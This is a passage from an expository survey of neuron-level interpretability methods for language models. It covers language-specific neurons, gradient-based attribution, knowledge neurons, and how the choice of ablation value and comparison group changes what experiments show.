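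The fourth neuron has the lowest entropy, although two languages share it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such neurons still count as specific to each of the languages that share them. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 "language-specific" neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each neuron belonged to 1.5 languages on average. For LLaMA-2's gated neurons, "active" means only that the gate is positive, so the score does not reflect whether the neuron adds or subtracts its write vector.

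Ablation showed that the selected neurons do matter. Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to questions in different languages, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Neurons at zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
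| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

For each language, removing its own neurons did the most harm. But removing the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as removing the French ones, so these sets are hardly specific to one language. The selection rule also mattered. When Tang and colleagues selected the same number of neurons in a smaller LLaMA-2 by the average size of their activation instead of its frequency, removing one language's neurons interfered more with other languages.

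One example suggests that these neurons control the form of an answer more than its content. When its Simplified Chinese neurons were set to zero, the model still answered a question about climbing Everest sensibly, but in Traditional characters mixed with English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy score, more cautiously calls the selected neurons "language-associated". According to its title, script matters more to these models than linguistic structure. Shared characters may well explain why about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in Tang and colleagues' study were the same. But script can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish and Indonesian both use the Latin alphabet, yet removing the French neurons lowered the score for Spanish by 1.22 and for Indonesian by only 0.57.

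Insertion also worked in LLaMA-2, which often answers in English when someone asks a question in another language. Raising a language's neurons to their average activation for that language increased the share of answers in the question's language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The rated quality of the answers rose in five of six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

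This raised the hope that boosting the neurons for a language would make a model better at tasks in it. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on tasks in English and tested the models in other languages. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Setting the neurons for the test language to their average activation changed Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese.

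The other task was to answer questions about a passage. The table gives the percentage of Llama's answers that matched the correct one exactly, with the neurons chosen by entropy:

| Language | No change | Neurons at average | Neurons at 90th percentile | Neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

Boosting the Chinese neurons gave worse results than switching them off. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell much less, from 77.5 to 62.8 when the neurons were set to their average, so many answers were probably close but worded differently. Mondal and colleagues also selected neurons with another rule, based on how often each activation exceeds a high percentile. Setting those neurons to their average raised the Chinese score from 56 to 61 but lowered the Vietnamese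 and Hindi scores. The two rules selected largely different neurons, which gives reason to doubt that either had found *the* Chinese neurons.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the neurons made the models worse at predicting text but did not significantly harm their performance on the tasks. This conclusion fits the sentence-pair task, where Llama lost at most 1.5 points, but not the results in the table above, where zeroing lowered scores by 9 to 23 points.

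Tuning the neurons was no more successful than boosting them. Mondal and colleagues trained small corrections to the weights of the attention layers and the selected neurons, leaving the other neurons unchanged. On the sentence-pair task, Hindi accuracy was 75.0% before they tuned the Hindi neurons and 74.9% after. Tuning random neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so forcing them to a fixed value destroys information that the task needs.

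There is also a simpler explanation for the lack of improvement. Tang and colleagues found most of the neurons in the first few and last few layers, where they believe the model converts each language into a shared representation and then back into words. Raising the activations of the neurons in the last layers helps a model that would otherwise answer in English. It would do little for the sentence-pair task, where the model only chooses one of three labels and writes nothing in Hindi.

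Selecting neurons by response may also miss some that affect how a model handles languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) looked for neurons that move a model's internal representation between language-specific regions and a shared one. Many of the neurons it found were not specific to any language, so selecting by entropy score would miss them.

Attention units, rather than MLP neurons, may carry skills from one language to another. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) trained small GPT-2 models, each on English and one of 15 other languages, then measured how giving the model a sentence's translation in the other language changed its preference for correct English grammar. Ablating units relevant to English grammar showed that the other language's influence came from attention units in the deep layers, not from MLP units.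 If larger models work the same way, boosting or tuning MLP neurons for Hindi would not change the main components that carry skills from English to Hindi.

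## Searching for neurons by their estimated effect

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which form more than 100 billion pairs, so nobody can ablate every set. Even testing neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation if each neuron is tested separately at each token. For a text of 1,024 tokens, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, and each would need its own run of the model. Many researchers therefore use gradients to estimate every neuron's effect, then intervene only on the neurons with the largest estimates.

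### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Let m be the measure of interest, such as the logit margin, and a the activation of one neuron. The derivative dm/da is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. A single backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives this derivative for every neuron in the model.

Suppose an experimenter changes the neuron from a_source, its value in the unedited run, to a_target. If m were a straight line in a, it would change by the slope times the distance. In general this is only an approximation:

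m(a_target) − m(a_source) ≈ (a_target − a_source) × dm/da

Here dm/da is the slope at a_source. In activation patching, a_target is the neuron's value on a second prompt. In zero ablation it is 0, so the estimated change is −a × dm/da. Investigators usually reverse the sign, so that the score is the neuron's contribution:

m(a) − m(0) ≈ a × dm/da

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed using the estimate for patching, as a fast substitute for running every intervention. Scoring all the neurons on a pair of prompts takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

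For example, suppose a logit margin depends on three neurons:

m = 0.5A + 2 min(B, 1) + 0.05C

The term min(B, 1) is the smaller of B and 1, so raising B above 1 has no further effect. With A = 2, B = 4 and C = 6, the margin is 3.3.

| Neuron | Activation | dm/da | Estimated contribution | Actual fall in m at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

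C has the highest activation but the smallest effect, so ranking by activation would be misleading. The gradient estimate is exact for A and C but misses the effect of B, the most important of the three. B is saturated, meaning that a small change from 4 has no effect but a change to 0 does. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates saturation with an equivalent function.

Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), corrects this by averaging the slope over the whole path from 0 to the actual activation:

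a × ∫₀¹ m′(αa) dα

Here m′(αa) is the slope when the activation is αa. For B, the slope is 2 on the first quarter of the path and 0 on the rest, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct. If the other neurons keep their values, the exact integral equals m(a) − m(0), because adding up the slope along the path gives the total change.

Computers have to approximate the integral with a limited number of points. With ten equally spaced points, only those at 0.4 and 0.8 fall on the sloping part of B's path, so the score is 1.6.

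### Where the estimates fail

Kramár and colleagues found a second common cause of missed components, besides saturation. A neuron's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the effect through later layers is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true total. To reduce this problem, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

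Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the main source of error. They expanded the effect of a change δ to second order:

change in m ≈ δ × dm/da + ½δ² × d²m/da²

The first-order estimate leaves out the second term, which depends on how m curves. Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the layers after the neuron rather than from its own activation function. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, so correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it worse. The right curvature can be computed with one extra backward pass. Even with that correction, the estimate would miss B, whose slope and curvature are both zero at 4. Zhang and Wang also have a version that splits the change into several steps, which would recover most of B's effect.

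Ablating the top-ranked neurons shows which effects the gradient overestimated, but it misses neurons that ranked too low to be tested because the gradient underestimated their effects. Kramár and colleagues check for such neurons by patching random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large the missed effects are likely to be.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for neurons that express particular facts. They studied BERT, a transformer from Google that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each of the 36,864 neurons at the blank by its estimated contribution to the probability of the right answer, "Dublin". To get this estimate, they raised the neuron's activation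 from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and computed the gradient at each step.

A neuron could get a high score by helping with grammar, so "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" filters the results across paraphrases. The reasoning is that different ways of asking for Ireland's capital share the fact but not the wording. For each prompt, the method keeps neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score. It then keeps only the neurons that appear for at least a set percentage of a fact's prompts. This percentage starts at 70% and is adjusted until the average for each relation, such as "capital of", is between two and five neurons per fact. The small number of neurons found per fact in BERT is therefore partly a result of this adjustment.

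The full dataset had 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 prompt templates per relation. The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Pairs of facts shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations.

Dai and colleagues then set each fact's neurons to zero or doubled their activations. For comparison, they did the same to neurons chosen with the same filter but by activation instead of integrated gradients. The table gives the average relative change in the probability of the right answer.

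| Neurons chosen by | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

A fall of 29.03% would take a probability of 40% to about 28%, so the model often still has a good chance of giving the right answer. Some fall is expected, because the method selects neurons that raise the probability. The comparison is more informative because it shows that strongly active neurons in BERT often have little effect on the answer.

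Some evidence also suggests that the neurons are specific to their facts. Their activation averaged 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first part. In another test, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that recurred most often among facts about birthplaces and set their write vectors to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing their activations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on birthplaces but only from 120.3 to 121.6 on other relations. In three similar tests, perplexity on other relations rose by 4% to 10%.

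The formula in the paper changes one neuron at a time, so its exact value is the effect of ablating that neuron. Calculating this separately for every neuron, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take 6.6 million runs of the model. But Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, so their program presumably scales many neurons together. If so, the estimate for a neuron can include an effect that it has only when others are also turned down.

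### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong in place of "those", and searched for neurons that raise the probability of the right word. One neuron in BERT appeared in the results for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of the nouns paired with "that".

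Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely before a noun and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to words that Niu and colleagues had not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". Zeroing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although grammar allows it before singular nouns ("scattered rioting") as well as plural ones ("scattered showers"). They infer that the neuron tracks how often words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

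Niu and colleagues make two arguments against calling such neurons stores of knowledge. First, the grammar neurons were as concentrated as the fact neurons and in the same upper layers, so the method does not find anything specific to facts. Second, the effects were too small to determine the model's answer, since zeroing the neurons changed the preferred word in at most 5.2% of sentences. They conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", and that the final choice depends on the rest of the model.

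The small number of changed answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT chose the right word in 97% to 100% of these sentences, and if its margin was wide, an ablation could remove much of the preference without reversing it. The argument about word patterns is stronger. Dai and colleagues measured only whether the model filled in a blank, and they leave open whether a model can use the stored information in other ways, such as for reasoning. Their results support the claim that a few neurons contribute to the answer "Dublin", but not that those neurons contain the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

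*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that the supposed knowledge neurons direct the flow of information without storing any. It applied the same attribution method to one layer on 20 prompts and found eight neurons that each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. A neuron with a positive and exact score must lower the probability when ablated alone, so the ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or the 20 neurons may interact. Finding the same neurons across such different prompts also conflicts with the overlap of only 0.09 that Dai and colleagues found between relations, so the result may not apply to their filtered sets.

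*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) explains weak effects differently, suggesting that a fact may be spread over so many neurons that each contributes little. If so, learned features would be better units than neurons. The attribution method is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons related to social bias and strengthen them.

### Verb agreement and state capitals

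Arora and colleagues used a different rule, called RelP, to find the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. The model runs normally, but the backward pass treats three of its nonlinear parts as constants: the attention weights, the divisor that normalises the residual stream, and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input. The score is again the difference between two activations times a derivative, but the derivative is now computed with those parts held constant.

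For neuron B in the example above, the same idea would replace min(B, 1) with B/4, which has the same value at B = 4. The derivative becomes 2 × ¼ = 0.5 and the score becomes 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct and takes one backward pass. The rule is still an approximation. If patching changed B from 4 to 2, the rule would predict that the margin falls by 1, but the margin would not change.

Gated neurons need a further correction. Their activation is a product of two numbers that both depend on the same input, so increasing the input by 1% increases the activation by about 2%. Without the correction, a neuron with an activation of 5.7 would pass back a total score of 11.4 to its inputs. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at the product.

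They tested each set of units in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of the logit margin that remains when they set everything outside the set to its average:

faithfulness = (m_set − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Here m_all is the margin in the intact model, m_none is the margin with all units set to their averages, and m_set is the margin with only the chosen units left alone. A perfect set scores 1. Completeness uses the same formula but with the chosen units set to their averages and the rest left alone, so a perfect set scores 0. The set of about 200 neurons for verb agreement is close to perfect on both measures, although the number in the paper's abstract is roughly 100.

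The attribution scores help explain why this takes far fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP output. Very large scores were more common among the neurons, so a small set of them accounted for more of the total effect. The top-scoring neurons were also spread more evenly through the model, while the top-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. With integrated gradients, the neuron sets had to be somewhat larger than the feature sets to do equally well, but with RelP this difference disappeared. So part of the apparent advantage of learned features came from the attribution method. RelP's advantage may depend on the kind of unit being searched. On a benchmark that searches among whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it had the same average error as ordinary attribution patching,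 0.08.

A second experiment traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could first identify Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4.

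Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, which supports the two-step account. Suppression changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Arora and colleagues chose the multiplier separately for each group, so these results are best cases. The 23 neurons they described are also less than a tenth of the high-scoring ones, so their selection partly explains why the sequence of steps looks so tidy.

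One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Multiplying its activation by a constant between 0 and 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another

Ablating neurons chosen for their estimated effect on a task should harm that task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by measuring the damage to other tasks. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. These domains come from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a separate network in the human brain.

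Each item had two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues scored each neuron at the last token before the answer:

score = (original activation − alternative activation) × gradient

The gradient is of the logit difference between the two answers. The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the items in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between two tasks' top neurons was 12.9% when the tasks came from the same domain and 3.0% when they came from different domains.

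They then ran the model on one task while ablating the neurons they had selected for another, setting each neuron to the value it would have on the alternative version of the item.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
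| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Damage within a domain was about ten times as large as damage across domains. Setting the neurons to zero and setting them to their averages gave similar results. The within-domain average of 25.9% mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19%.

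Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. All the two- and three-operand arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Scoring neurons just before the answer may favour those that help produce a particular kind of answer. Han and colleagues have some evidence against a purely superficial explanation. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The effect also remained when they controlled for similarity in meaning between prompts. But GPT-2 may also lack neurons that produce the right kind of answer, so its result doesn't show whether the shared neurons do the reasoning or help write the answer.

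### Neurons that matter only in combination

The learned mask in GAN Dissection also uses gradients. Partial ablation multiplies an activation by 1 − α, and at α = 0 the derivative of m with respect to α is −a × dm/da, the first-order estimate for zero ablation. Attribution calculates this estimate once and ranks the neurons by it, so its top 20 are the best set of 20 only if the estimates are accurate and the effects add up. The mask search adjusts all the coefficients slightly, recalculates the gradient in the edited network and repeats. It therefore optimises the joint effect of a set, minus the penalty for large coefficients.

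Both methods can miss neurons that can substitute for each other. Suppose m = 2 min(D + E, 1), and D and E are both 1. Zeroing either neuron leaves m at 2, but zeroing both reduces it to 0. The slope of m is zero for each neuron, so attribution gives both a score of zero. Integrated gradients does the same if it changes only one neuron at a time, because ablating either one alone has no effect.

Whether the mask search finds this pair by ablation depends on the starting coefficients. If both start at 0.6, the activations are 0.4 each and their sum is below 1, so the gradient is nonzero and turning the activations down further would reduce m. If both start at 0.3, the sum is 1.4 and the gradient is zero, so the penalty pushes both coefficients back towards zero. GAN Dissection sets the starting values by each unit's overlap with the object, so it is most likely to miss backup units that both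 overlap poorly with it.

Integrated gradients can find the pair by scaling both neurons together from 0 to 1. Each neuron has a slope of 2 on the first half of the path, which gives it a score of 1, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of 2. But scaling thousands of neurons together puts the network in states that ordinary text may never produce.

Insertion has the opposite problem, because it can miss neurons that work only together. If m = D × E and both neurons are 0, raising either one alone leaves m at 0, so both have a slope of zero. If both are 1, each has an ablation score of 1, and the two scores add up to twice the effect of removing both neurons.

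Zhang and Wang's second-order expansion has an extra term for every pair of components that an experimenter changes together. The number of calculations needed to measure all these terms grows with the square of the number of components, so Zhang and Wang correct only the estimates for single components. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) limits the search to the knowledge neurons already found for a fact. It suppresses each one alone, then suppresses those that had little effect in pairs to see whether the probability of the right answer falls. Four neurons form only six pairs, but the search can't find a backup neuron that attribution left out at the start.

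## What value to give an ablated neuron, and what to compare it with

After finding a neuron, the experimenter has to choose what value to set it to. Setting it to zero removes everything the neuron adds to the residual stream, but zero isn't neutral for a neuron whose activation is never near zero on ordinary text. Researchers therefore use several other values, each to test a different claim.

| Method | Value forced into the neuron | What a large effect shows |
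|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The model relies on what the neuron normally adds |
| Mean ablation | Its average over other inputs | The model relies on how the activation differs from its average |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, picked at random | The model relies on the activation fitting this input |
| Activation patching | Its value on a chosen second input | The neuron carries a difference between the two inputs that affects the output |
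| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | No fixed value can stand in for the neuron |

Suppose a model answers questions about the capitals of ten countries. Neuron A has an activation near 2.5 on every question. Neuron B has an activation of 5 on the question about France and 0 on the other nine. Each raises the logit margin by 0.4 per unit of activation. On the French question, setting A to zero lowers the margin by 1.0, but setting it to its average, or to its value on the question about Sweden, changes almost nothing. Setting B to zero or to its value on the Swedish question lowers the margin by 2.0, and setting it to its average of 0.5 lowers the margin by 1.8.

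Zeroing alone would show that both neurons help the model name Paris, but not that A helps in the same way whichever country the question is about. A supplies a constant value that the model relies on, but no information about France.

### The constant that does the least damage

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways a forced value can do harm: deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers use, and spoofing, which gives those layers wrong information. If a neuron has an activation of 10 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, zeroing it in a sentence with a plural subject deletes the information that the subject is plural and also makes it look singular to later layers.

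To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that changes the model's output least on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component forced to a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the mean.

In the plural example, suppose half the sentences are plural and damage is the square of the change in activation. Zeroing the neuron does no damage to singular sentences and 100 to plural ones, an average of 50. Resampling gives the neuron the wrong value half the time, so its average damage is also 50. Setting the neuron to 5 does 25 to every sentence, the lowest average of any constant. Here the best constant is the mean activation, but the two can differ when later layers respond nonlinearly.

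A random replacement value that doesn't depend on the input can't do less damage on average than the best constant, a*, because its average damage is an average of the damage from individual constants.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". They ablated whole attention heads and MLP blocks, not neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If the optimal constant removes as much information as the other values, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing.

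They also ranked the components by how much damage each ablation method caused, and compared these rankings with one from patching, where the second prompt had different names. The correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zeroing, which was therefore the worst guide to which components carry the names.

Optimal ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because the search may find a value that makes the model solve the task by a route it doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping spare routes. The method measures how well the model could do without a component's information, which may differ from what the component contributes in an ordinary run.

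### How the second prompt and the metric change the result

Activation patching requires a second input, and the choice of input can change which components look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied a version with three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the second uses a corrupted version of it. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If this makes the model answer "Paris" again, the component matters.

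They corrupted prompts either by replacing the Eiffel Tower with another landmark, such as the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP blocks five layers at a time peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but hardly at all with a replaced landmark. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. The choice of corruption could therefore change how precisely the method appears to locate where the model stores facts.

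Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. Their evidence comes from the sentences about Mary and John, where three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads give that name 0.58 of their attention on average. When the names in the prompt are swapped, the pattern stays the same with the roles reversed. When noise is added instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct these three brought back the model's full preference for the right name in swapped prompts, but only about half of it in noisy ones.

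The choice of metric matters too. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the swapped prompts, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. The missed head caused a fall of 0.022. They detected it when they measured the difference between the two names' logits, which has no such lower limit.

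Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens and measuring logit differences. But patching reveals only components that carry what differs between the two prompts, so the results depend on which tokens are swapped. They missed most of the three heads that copy the answer when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every method found all three when they changed the first mentions of both names.

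### The 18 "Lion King" neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, includes a demonstration with a riddle about *The Lion King*. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives the figures. Qwen3-32B answers the riddle with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons makes it answer "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves "Scar" at 0.91.

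To solve the riddle, the model has to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar, who killed Simba's father. After the ablation, the model answers "Simba", the result of the first step.

The comparison with random neurons shows that it matters which 18 are removed. It doesn't show how many of the 18 the model needs, whether other neurons would work as well, or what information the group carries. According to Yavuz, the essay also doesn't report which intervention removed the neurons. Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, selecting each group partly by the measured effect of single neurons and partly by gradient estimates, and intervening only at the last token of the prompt.

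The first study tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. It measured the logit margin between the right letter and the wrong one.

| Value given to the neurons | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| 12 selected neurons, zero | 27% |
| 12 random neurons, zero | 0% |
| 12 selected neurons, values from another capital question | About 0% |
| 12 selected neurons, average over other capital questions | 0% |

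The 12 neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12, like neuron A in the example above. Yet by the usual standards, the first two rows look like strong evidence that these neurons matter to the questions. Zeroing them also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and their effects added up almost perfectly.

Zeroing the neurons always weakened the right answer, which was A for some questions and B for others, so a constant push towards one letter can't explain the effect. The neurons may instead affect how strongly later layers promote an answer, whichever letter it is. Either way, the model relies on them, but it would be a mistake to call them neurons for capital cities.

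### How much of a group is necessary?

The second study used two-step questions, like the riddle. For "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", the intermediate answer is France and the final one is Paris. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each model, kept those where it answered the full question and both steps correctly by a margin of at least 1. This left 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

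Yavuz ran each model on only the first step of a question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of 12 neurons into the run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Patching the selected neurons raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the final answer's logit by 3.7.

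These neurons respond to what the question is about, but part of the effect is simple disruption. When Yavuz patched in activations from a different two-step question, unrelated to Simba or France, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. Each group's effect was mostly specific to its own question. When Yavuz patched the same neurons in other questions, using activations from each question's own first step, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

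A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Other questions often required fewer neurons. No question required all 12, and in each model a single neuron was enough for at least one question.

Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of the 10 questions that patching had flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. So finding one subset that changes an answer doesn't show that it is the only one that could.

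Arithmetic alone can produce two separate groups of neurons that each flip the answer when ablated, so such pairs don't prove that these models have two separate mechanisms for the same answer. Suppose ablating each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 5, any six neurons will flip the answer, and so will the other six. If the model is more confident and the margin is 6, it takes seven of the same neurons, and 12 neurons can't supply two separate groups of seven.

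The data fit this explanation. The full group flipped 15 questions with a margin below 4, and in 13 of them separate subsets could each flip the question on their own. Among the questions it flipped with a larger margin, this was true of only 4 of 13. The sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down somewhat, also predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

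The study is small. Its models have 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, no model contributed more than 11 two-step questions, and Yavuz drew only one random group per question. Yavuz also did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. All the subsets come from 12 neurons that Yavuz had selected beforehand, so the search could not find alternatives elsewhere in the model.

In contrast, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. The two results may not conflict, because Yavuz's models often gave the intermediate answer by mistake even without an intervention, and solved only about half of the original 20 questions. Patching then pushed them towards an answer they were already close to giving, which should take fewer neurons than making a model get a well-known fact wrong.

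### Choosing the comparison

Ablation does more damage in some layers than in others, so a random group is a fair comparison only if it has the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected group. A single random group is also not enough to show how much the damage varies between random groups.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared each selected set of neurons with 20 random sets. It studied models that classify a speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired from their spoken description of a picture. For each classification, the researchers selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose gates differed most in how often they were positive, and set them to zero. Only 7 of 24 selected sets had a reliably larger effect than the random sets in the expected direction. In one model, zeroing the "healthy" neurons flipped 88% of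 its correct "healthy" classifications. Zeroing random sets flipped 16%, so not all of the 88% is evidence for the selected neurons.

Sets of neurons matched by layer can still differ in activity. A rule that selects highly active neurons will find some whose removal does damage simply because they normally add a lot to the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared each of their eight strongest sets with 20 other sets that also matched it in how often the gates were positive and in the gates' average value, and six of the eight still stood out from their matched sets.

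This control might not have exposed the neurons in Yavuz's first study. If two neurons both have a constant activation of 2.5, one can matter more than the other because its write vector points in a direction that later layers use. To find out whether the neurons carry information about a question, an experimenter has to give them values from other questions.

### Matching the size of the change

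Some places in a network may be fragile, so that any large enough change there does damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers, using whole blocks instead of neurons. They replaced a block's output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy. Then they shuffled the resulting per-channel changes among the channels and applied them at the same place. The shuffled change has the same size but no relation to what the block computed.

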